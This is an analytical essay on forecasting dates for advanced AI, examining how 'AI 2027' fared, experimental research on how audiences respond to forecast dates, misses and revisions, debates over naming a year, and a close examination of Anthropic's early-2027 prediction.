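"AI 2027" predicted too much progress on SWE-bench and overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. Its authors also shared a graph of time horizons that didn't match their own model. By February, progress had been 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought it had failed badly.

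The way they wrote the story may also have made its timeline too short. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that choosing the most likely length for each step doesn't give the most likely length for the whole, because a step can run far over its expected time but can't take less than zero time.

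Suppose a story has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 4 months, a 30% chance of taking 8 and a 20% chance of taking 16. If an author picks the most likely length for each step, the story will last 12 months, but the chance of all three steps going that quickly is only one in eight. The most likely total is 16 months, and the chance of it being 24 months or more is slightly better than even. Lifland answered that the group's modal year referred to the arrival of a superhuman coder, not to the sum of the story's steps. He said that they wrote the story partly by choosing what felt most likely and partly by keeping the whole plausible. This is a reason to keep the year in the title, but the events within the story could still follow one another too quickly.

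Readers mostly went wrong by comparing unlike things. Newspapers compared a mode with a median and one author's date with another's. Sacks and Krishnan used the events of 2025 to judge claims about later years. Marcus treated a later median as proof that AGI would not come early. It would be a similar mistake to take the November update as proof that the scenario had been right, because the authors had changed their forecast but the predicted event still hadn't happened.

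But readers who saw instability in the forecasts had a point. With σ = 0.8 again, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median implies about a 42% chance of AGI before 2028. His January 2026 median implies only about 12%, so a shift of two and a half years in the median cut the implied chance by more than two thirds. Ten months later, the group's range was 35–65%. Each change had stated reasons, but an official who had planned around any one of these numbers would have had to start again within a year.

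The title made much of the confusion likely. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median date for AGI of 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, he had said publicly that his median was 2028. He therefore thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI, and his co-authors' dates were mostly later still. The group could expect any later date to look like a retreat from the title, even if the forecast had never been as early as the title implied. They added a note explaining this to the introduction more than seven months after publication, when critics were already announcing the postponement. In July 2026 the group released another scenario, titled "AI 2040: Plan A".

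## How do audiences react to dates, misses and revisions?

We can't tell whether readers of "AI 2027" were reacting to its early date, its missed predictions or its revisions, because they saw all three within two years. Experimenters can separate these effects by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same forecast. Few have done this with AI dates, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts of snow, floods, lava and rising seas.

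### Does an earlier date cause more worry?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people take AI more seriously when its arrival seems near (abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages forecasting that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They measured concern about job loss and support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and public money for retraining.

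Earlier dates generally did not increase people's concern or their support for any of the policies. As a group, people who read one of the three messages worried more about technological unemployment than the control group did, but they did not support the policies more. Only the message about 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss within ten years.

That last result is odd, because a forecast for 2026 gives people far more reason to fear for their jobs in the next ten years than a forecast for 2060 does. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the nearer dates less credible, but surveys of what the public expects don't clearly support this. In Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median American in 2023 expected human-level AI in five years, so a message about 2030 should not have seemed far-fetched. But respondents in another survey put AGI more than 20 years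 away. The public's dates seem to depend on the question at least as much as researchers' dates do.

Chance may be enough to explain the odd result. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, but smaller differences will often be missed, so two messages with similar small effects could easily produce one significant result and one that isn't. The safer conclusion is that moving the date by more than thirty years made no large difference.

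UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. The paper's abstract, which is the better guide, reports no such general effect. It also connects the result to wider research showing that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. Campaigners who name an early year to win support for a policy are relying on an effect that did not appear when this experiment tested for it.

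### When the unlikely happens

If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and it does arrive by then, the forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake, but listeners may still blame them. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether listeners' reactions depend on how the forecaster expressed the chance.

In one experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist told them that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or gave both the word and the number, in either order. The participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, then learned that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 kilometres and rated him or her again. Ratings fell in every group, most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". They fell almost as much when the number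 followed the word in brackets as when the word appeared alone. Format accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in how far the ratings fell.

Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, compared single-number forecasts of floods and forest fires, such as "20%", with ranges such as "10–30%". After the unlikely event happened, forecasters who had given a range lost about as much credibility as those who had given a single number. The format affected what people thought of the expert, but across the three experiments it had no overall effect on whether they would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance.

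Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible, but their participants only saw cases in which the unlikely event happened. Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 people from the United States and Canada, added cases in which the more likely outcome happened. Some participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read that a rise was "likely" or had about a 70% or 75% chance. All imagined acting on the forecast and then learned what the stock had done.

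When the stock rose against the odds, the adviser who had given a number again did better than the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" did better, by 0.80 and 0.46. For the high probabilities, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

The researchers argue that people hear advice in a forecast. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like a recommendation not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possible rise and leaves the recommendation unclear. Clear advice gets more credit when it works and more blame when it fails. Participants in the second experiment did find the recommendation clearer when the adviser said "unlikely". The researchers also checked whether people take "unlikely" to mean much less than 20%,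 which would make the miss look worse, but participants translated it as 48% on average.

Numbers are therefore not always safer than words for a forecaster's reputation. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance fail to happen four times in five. By the first experiment's figures, saying "unlikely" instead of "20%" gains 0.80 standard deviations of credibility when the event doesn't happen and loses 0.96 when it does, an average gain of 0.45 per forecast (0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96). The second experiment's figures, with a 25% chance, give an average gain of about 0.15. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that numbers protect a forecaster's credibility when an unlikely event happens and reduce it in the more common case when the event doesn't. The calculation also leaves out one benefit of numbers, which is that participants thought they made the probability clearer.

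One result suggests that good calibration does little to earn a forecaster trust. The researchers scored each forecast by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome. Once they allowed for whether the implied advice had worked out, this score had almost no relation to the adviser's credibility. If people judge AI forecasts the same way, their trust in someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2028 will depend mainly on whether the advice they took from the forecast worked out.

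### Revised forecasts

Weather forecasters often learn that an earlier forecast is probably wrong, and some delay changing it because they fear that inconsistency will make people trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters warned people in western Washington State to expect historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

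Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared how much trust is lost when a forecast is revised and when it is wrong. In three experiments, students saw snow forecasts on Monday and Tuesday and were told to recommend closing schools on Wednesday if they expected at least six inches. They earned cash for good decisions. Tuesday's forecast either repeated Monday's or differed from it by an inch or two, and then proved either exactly right or two inches off. The table gives the resulting loss of trust in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

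| Experiment | Students analysed | Loss from revising, before the outcome | Loss from revising, after the outcome | Loss from error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 363 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Revising a forecast lowered trust in every experiment, but being wrong lowered it more. Revising lowered trust most in the third experiment, where every revision crossed the six-inch line and so changed what the student ought to do. A forecaster with new information often has to choose between revising the forecast and repeating one that is probably wrong. In the first two experiments, students trusted revised forecasts that proved right more than unchanged forecasts that proved wrong. In the third, the difference was not significant.

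In a later experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, used slightly modified forecasts from a real snowstorm. Each of 398 students made 130 decisions. An extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. An extra inch of revision lowered those odds by 7 or 8%, so revising slightly increased trust, the opposite of what they had predicted.

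The particular storm may be the reason. Most of the revisions were upwards, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than the latest forecast predicted, so the forecaster soon proved right to have raised the estimate. Only 31% of the revisions crossed the six-inch line, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest, more generally, that people take a revision as a sign of uncertainty and are then less shocked by an error. The range of snowfall that wouldn't surprise students widened by 0.62 inches for each extra inch of revision.

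Half of the students also saw the probability of six or more inches. Seeing it cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%, reduced the effect of errors, and led to slightly better decisions about closing schools. The gain in trust was small, from an average of 3.82 to 3.99 on a six-point scale.

How much people trust a forecaster may depend on whether the forecaster has become more or less certain. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle's *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* described a fictional climate scientist who had published a range for future warming in 2001 and another in 2014. In the first experiment, participants trusted the scientist more when the second range was narrower than the first. They also rated the same final range as better and more trustworthy if it followed a wider one.

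This doesn't contradict the snow results, because the snow forecasters changed their best estimate, whereas the climate scientist changed the stated uncertainty. People may assume that a new estimate reflects new information but take growing doubt as a sign that the expert knows less than they thought. That would be unfair to a forecaster who has just found a good reason for doubt. The evidence is weak, though, because Løhre and colleagues presented it on a poster without sample sizes, and participants in their second experiment did not trust narrowing forecasts more overall.

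The second experiment suggested that lowering the bottom of the range reduces trust but raising the top does not. The researchers had expected this, because a higher upper limit for sea-level rise can sound like a warning of more danger rather than an admission of more doubt. For AI, the early end of the range is more alarming. If people react similarly, a forecaster who widens "2030 to 2040" to "2027 to 2040" will lose less trust than one who widens it to "2030 to 2050". This is an extrapolation from a result that narrowly missed statistical significance for trust.

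### Ranges and admissions of ignorance

Persuasion research has often found that people believe confident speakers, which gives forecasters a motive to name a single year. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues tested whether giving a range reduces trust. A nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults read a prediction about sea level over the next hundred years.

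In the experiment reported in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), some participants read only that the sea would rise about four feet. Others also read that it could rise as much as seven feet, and a third group read that it could rise as little as one foot or as much as seven. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those given the full range than among those given the single figure. According to the paper's abstract, adding only the worst case did not have this benefit. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* adds that people who saw the full range also thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem.

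Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit. Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single figure. The results held across political parties and levels of education.

AI forecasters have both kinds of uncertainty to report. A range such as "probably between 2028 and 2045" corresponds to the sea-level range of one to seven feet, and a warning that a war or an unforeseen discovery could invalidate the whole calculation corresponds to the mention of storm surges. The warning may be more important, since nobody knows how well any of the models describes the route to AGI. But if the sea-level result carries over, audiences will react badly to the warning and not to the range.

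Other experiments looked at uncertainty about present facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with about 5,800 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature, given either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. In the four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the figure but did not significantly reduce trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure more, and also slightly reduced trust in the source. The field test, which about 1,700 readers completed, found no significant changes in trust.

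A larger experiment supports the result for ranges. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. Those who saw a range may have trusted the number slightly less, but they trusted its source just as much. Trusting a number slightly less is a sensible reaction to being told that it is uncertain, so any such drop is not a reason to leave out the range.

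An audience's average reaction can hide opposite reactions within it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of government estimates of environmental health risks, in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A forecaster who gives a range can expect some hostile replies even if most of the audience approves.

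Higher trust isn't always good either. The journalist Ezra Klein has warned that people may trust a speaker too much for speaking in probabilities. He thinks opening an essay with "60% confident" can make readers less sceptical of the aggressive argument that follows. Most of these experiments can't address that worry, because they measured how much people trusted a source and not whether the source deserved it.

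### False alarms

People who hear several false alarms about AGI may ignore the next warning. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this reaction with a task about icy roads. On each of 60 nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

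A computer program advised most participants when to salt the roads. The researchers varied how readily it advised salting, which changed the number of false alarms. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so the number of freezes without a warning can be calculated from the other figures.

| Program advises salting if the chance of freezing is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Average trust (1 to 6) |
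| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but people followed the advice most at the two middle settings. At 40%, where trust was highest, the advice had no measurable influence, since people made the same choices as those without the program's advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) carries a press release in which LeClerc and Joslyn call the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate.

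Stating the chance of freezing alongside the advice worked better than issuing fewer warnings. It raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74, and people followed the advice more and made better decisions. Increasing the program's warning threshold from 20% to 40% raised trust by only 0.13 and left nine more freezes without a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on decisions or on how far people followed the advice.

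In a related experiment with 164 people, explaining why following the advice would help in the long run did not increase trust or improve decisions. Another team also found little evidence that such an explanation could replace the probabilities. These explanations covered only how to turn a probability into advice, not the evidence behind it, so the results don't show that giving the public technical reasons for an AI date is useless.

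It is less clear how long the damage from false alarms lasts. In an earlier version of the road task, people who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. But studies of real hurricanes suggest that most people who have evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

### From snow to AI

Students in the 2023 snow experiment each saw 130 pairs of forecasts in a single session, with the outcome shown after each pair, so by the end they had good evidence of how much to trust the source. Someone who hears a date for AGI may wait twenty years for one outcome. The experiment's findings on error therefore apply best to the smaller predictions that AI forecasters make along the way, such as next year's benchmark scores, and only if the audience hears how those turned out.

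The snow ratings that students gave before they knew the outcome are more relevant to AI dates, because people now judge revised AI forecasts without knowing who will be right. In the 2020 experiments, a revision lowered trust less before people knew the outcome than afterwards. In the 2023 experiment, it slightly raised trust before the outcome was known. This suggests that a revision alone may do modest harm. But a snow forecast changes once and the outcome is known the next day, while an AI forecaster may change dates five times before the outcome is known. Other research has found that people expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, so an AI forecaster who reverses course may surprise them more than one who keeps moving the date later.

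Burgeno and Joslyn measured calculative trust, which rests on a source's past performance. They distinguish it from relational trust, which rests on the source's intentions and attitudes. Listeners have no record on AGI to examine, so they probably rely more on relational trust, which favours the cultural reading of dates. This also makes the forecaster's identity more important than it was in the snow task, where the forecasts came from an invented weather service. Sentience Institute found that only 23% of American adults trust AI companies to put safety ahead of profits, so an AI executive may gain less from adding a careful range to a forecast than a climate scientist did.

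The experimenters could also tell participants what had happened, and nobody in the road task disputed whether the temperature had fallen below freezing. Definitions of AGI differ, so people may argue for years about whether it has been reached. None of these experiments shows how an audience reacts when the outcome is in dispute.

Group loyalty seems a smaller obstacle, at least among the general public. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted a figure on migration or climate, but not how they reacted to the stated uncertainty. AI also divides the public less than migration or climate does. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI has not yet become a strongly polarising political issue. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the source only slightly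 in several large experiments on different subjects, so this is the result most likely to hold for predicted AI dates. But these experiments recruited students and members of the public, whereas the people who follow AI dates most closely are researchers, investors, officials and campaigners, many of whom already identify with one side.

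## Should forecasters name a year at all?

People who expect AI to transform the world soon are divided over whether to name a year. Some think that a forecast without one is too vague to test or act on. Others think that naming a year claims knowledge nobody has, and that if the year passes without the predicted change, the public will also dismiss warnings that never depended on that date.

### The case for being specific

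In the introduction to "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". They wanted theirs to be concrete enough for people to judge, years later, who had been right. They also said that working through a whole sequence of events made them notice questions they had missed, and compared the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that people who disagreed would make concrete predictions too.

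Eli Lifland told Filan that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. He thought many readers had changed their expectations in the right direction. But the title, AI 2027, drew more attention to the date than the authors had anticipated, and some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed by the alternative scenarios, so the year did less to bring out rival forecasts than to attract readers.

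Most of these reasons support describing a detailed sequence of events, which could run from "year one" to "year five" without calendar dates. Scoring a forecast does require calendar dates, because a prediction about what will happen two years after some breakthrough can't fail until the breakthrough comes. The detail also made the scenario's dates hard to change when its authors revised their own predicted dates.

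### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked forum readers to dispute his view of Open Philanthropy's timelines. He said he had responded to Cotra's 2050 date by saying that nobody knows. One participant replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates all along. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten", which the participant read as a median of late 2028. He had also strongly attacked the 2050 date while rarely criticising very early ones. The participant argued that if AI capable of destroying humanity comes after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied dates will have done worse than Cotra's published one.

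Yudkowsky answered that he had shaken his head at the title "AI 2027", which he thought was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". In the same reply, he compared the timelines people trade to astrological signs. The comparison suits a bare year better than a forecast with published inputs, because people can measure those inputs and correct the forecast.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted that this may have been his own error. In the authors' survey on the title, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight he thought only the third would have been better.

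Another participant thought the title mattered little. If AI is clearly not a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors for the year they chose, and if it still looks like one, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. But "2029" would have been closer to the authors' medians.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered Yudkowsky better by arguing that people who believe AI is that close should say so loudly, partly so that they "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". Yudkowsky's critic had to infer his dates from a bet, a joke and the targets of his criticism. Forecasters who express urgency without a date leave listeners to guess one, and can later say the listeners guessed wrong.

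### Knowing that AI is coming without knowing when

Yudkowsky had made a more careful case against dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from October 2017. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it", and that people can feel that way until shortly before someone succeeds. He concluded that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead, although they can sometimes predict what a technology will do whenever it comes.

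He had also questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, and one said unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are one-sided, since Simon, Minsky and Good made the opposite error of expecting AI too soon. But errors in both directions support his view that how near or far a technology feels is a poor guide to when it will arrive. They count less against extending a measured trend, such as METR's, as long as the forecaster admits how uncertain the result is. The essay is also consistent with his bet with Caplan that year, because a bet at even odds is not a confident prediction.

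The essay argues that people should prepare anyway. Yudkowsky, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky thinks people wait because they fear looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. In follow-up experiments, 75% of students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people can "either act despite that, or not act".

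A famous year can partly serve as the missing alarm, because it lets people discuss the danger without seeming odd. But people can also tell when the prediction was wrong, and false alarms lowered trust in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on icy roads.

### "Enough about AI timelines"

Six days after "AI 2027" came out, Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argued that people already knew what they needed to know. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. She accepted that a good estimate can guide someone's work or persuade outsiders, and cited "AI 2027" as an example. But she thought a strong plan shouldn't change every time an estimate is revised. She had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse.

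Elmore thought such people were treating the median as a deadline. The hypothetical forecaster in the first section had a median of April 2029 but still gave a 32% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2031. For that forecaster, a project with benefits in 2031 is a better choice than one with immediate benefits if the later project would do slightly more than three times as much good.

One reader agreed about medians but thought narrower estimates would still help with some decisions. The reader argued that campaigners need a different political strategy if the current US administration will make the crucial choices, and that public campaigns are worth less relative to research if the people making those choices won't remember what anyone said in 2025. The reader added that forecasts based on data had already persuaded people in government who didn't share Elmore's view of the risk. Elmore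 replied that dates cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

She is right about small revisions, but her own case also depends on timing, since she wrote that the risk was "too close". A campaign to stop development now is justified only if there is a serious chance that dangerous AI will arrive within years, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will arrive in a particular year. Helen Toner made a similar point that month in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), writing that the prospect of human-level AI even in the 2030s "should be jarring". A forecaster can convey that urgency by naming a decade.

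### Should worried people reassess in 2028?

In mid-2025 a LessWrong user known as Val proposed using the year in the scenario's title as a test. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that the community "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 came and the situation felt much as it had in 2025. Val compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Val suspected that some of the alarm came from emotional distress, in which case AGI would always seem imminent. People who agreed on a date in advance would find it harder to keep postponing the question.

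Habryka objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He said 2028 made no sense as a test for about 80% of the forecasts people had registered. Val hadn't known this and conceded that the post didn't engage with those forecasts. Another commenter thought the misunderstanding was natural because "AI 2027" and similar works reach far more people than later forecasts do.

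A calculation supports Habryka. Suppose that in June 2025 one forecaster had a median of the end of 2028 and another a median of mid-2034, both with the spread used in the first section (σ = 0.8). The first would give a 34% chance of AGI by January 2028, and the second 6%. Suppose also that a reader compares each forecaster with a sceptic who gives no chance of AGI by then, and initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028, the reader's confidence in the sceptic should rise from 50% to 60% against the first forecaster, but only to 52% against the second.

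A world that felt unchanged would be stronger evidence, because the first forecaster should expect visible progress before AGI arrives. Commenters suggested watching whether AI companies kept increasing their revenues and building larger training systems. By late 2026 Val's condition already looked unlikely to hold, since AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

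Others in the replies pointed out that a late arrival would be little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be. This is the strongest reason to keep a warning separate from its date. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expects effective altruists to lose some credibility because they overestimate how near AGI is. But the commenter argues that even if 76% of experts think current methods are unlikely to lead to AGI, most of them may still give it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify working on the risk. Val doubted that most people can hold a 10% chance in mind without rounding it to "won't happen" or "certain".

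### Do early dates feed a race?

Val also noticed that a forecast can change what it predicts. If 2027 passes quietly, believers could say the warning worked. People more often worry that an early date will convince companies and governments that they must hurry to win. The hosts of the private talk in 2018 kept their early dates confidential for a similar reason.

There is little direct evidence that naming a year makes people hurry. *AI 2027 Response Followup*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that Kokotajlo spent years seeing AI research as a race that OpenAI had to win, and that AI 2027 takes the same view. Even if so, that doesn't show that the scenario made anyone hurry. Val says that a rationality training centre helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI, but the warnings in that story are about AI's power and don't involve a date.

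"AI 2027" could still discourage cooperation. Lifland said the authors tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months, but the alternatives required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. A reader who accepts this may conclude that a longer pause is hopeless.

If forecasts of early dates speed up a race to build AI, spending is an obvious place to look for the effect. Cotra's 2020 forecast of spending on training came close to what companies later spent, so there is no large unexplained surge to attribute to later forecasts. This evidence is weak because earlier enthusiasm for AI may already have shaped the trend she extended, and because it doesn't cover governments. Memos or budgets showing that officials or executives acted on a published date would be much better evidence. An early date also gives people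 who fear AI a stronger reason to slow it down, so the overall effect probably depends on whether readers think AI is dangerous, as well as whether they believe the date.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next title, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. This makes clear that the date depends partly on policy, but anyone who sees only the title could easily think that the group now predicts 2040.

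### Planning for more than one date

Many people on both sides could accept plans that work whether AI arrives early or late. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, calls a plan bad if it assumes superintelligence won't come in 2027 or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios to test their policies against, ranging from a collapse of progress to an intelligence explosion.

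Suppose an official can afford only one of three programmes and scores each from 0 to 10 for how much good it would do. The numbers are invented. The last column assumes a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, a 40% chance between 2031 and 2040, and a 30% chance that it comes later or never.

| Programme | AGI by 2030 | AGI in 2031–2040 | Later or never | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency measures now | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |
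| Ten years of training specialists | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Rules that apply once AI reaches a stated ability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

The rules do best because they depend on what AI can do, not on the date. If the chances change to 50%, 30% and 20%, emergency measures do slightly better, 5.1 to 4.8. If they change to 10%, 40% and 50%, training does best, 6.0 to 4.5. A flexible plan is therefore not always best, and better forecasts are still useful, but with a flexible plan the official loses less by being wrong about the date.

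*Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this uncertainty, argues that the uncertainty matters even more for what people do as a group than for what each does alone. A reply to Val's post illustrates this with ten funders who all correctly believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If each pays for the project at the top of its list, all ten will choose quick projects, and work that needs thirty years will get nothing, although the funders together could have afforded some of it.

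Habryka thinks the focus on early dates makes some sense, because people have to act now if AI is coming very soon but will have time to respond if it comes later. Another commenter replied that early forecasts spread because they are striking, so the attention they get is unlikely to match what good strategy requires. The commenter argued that planners should first correct for that and then decide how much extra weight to give early arrival. Habryka largely agreed, and said he would be glad to work with people who wanted to write something like "AI 2027" for a later date.

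## How can advocates and critics argue about dates and stay credible?

In its March 2025 advice on the US government's AI plan, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Supporters could repeat that date and sceptics could call it a sales pitch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the forecast was very unlikely to come true, but he examined it closely in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He worked out what would count as success, what people should see along the way and why he doubted the forecast. He was open to early dates in general, and thought such AI was more likely than not within ten years.

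### Making Anthropic's forecast testable

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, had described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. Greenblatt translated this into work that the AI could do with little or no human help:

- research and development at an AI company
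- scientific research that people can do remotely, for any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The test is generous because it stretches "early 2027" to the middle of the year and a single success would prevent a clear miss. He also asked readers to correct him if he had misread the company.

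Anthropic's confidence was harder to judge. In its submission to the government, it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company cited an essay by Amodei for this date, but in that essay he acknowledged that it could take much longer. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

These two numbers determine how much the outcome should change a reader's mind. A reader who starts out giving each view a 50% chance of being right should become about 65% confident in Greenblatt's if the forecast fails (0.94 ÷ 1.44), and about 89% confident in Anthropic's if it comes true (0.50 ÷ 0.56). Greenblatt accordingly wrote that one miss shouldn't change people's views too much, though he wanted the people who made the forecast to admit the miss.

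His main reason for doubt was that AI would have to improve much faster than METR's trend, which projected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating engineering. He considered three ways progress could outpace the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but he expected a large effect only from more capable systems. The time horizon might start doubling faster, but nearly all of that speedup would have to come within the next two doublings. A breakthrough might change the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once in ten years.

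He had more sympathy for the argument that another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering, since in the previous 18 months AI had gone from almost no ability to work independently on software to being fairly good at it. This made him less certain. But even if AI did all engineering by the end of 2026, he thought Anthropic's date would probably be too early, because the remaining abilities could take another one to four years.

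### The signs along the way

Anthropic had published hardly any predictions for the months before its date, so Greenblatt constructed some. He started from the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI of roughly this level arrives in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. He therefore had to fit the scenario's remaining 27 months into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened the steps to about 60% of their length.

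| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require | Evidence by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes a day's task | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes a two-week task | Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4 in April, but tasks fell well short |
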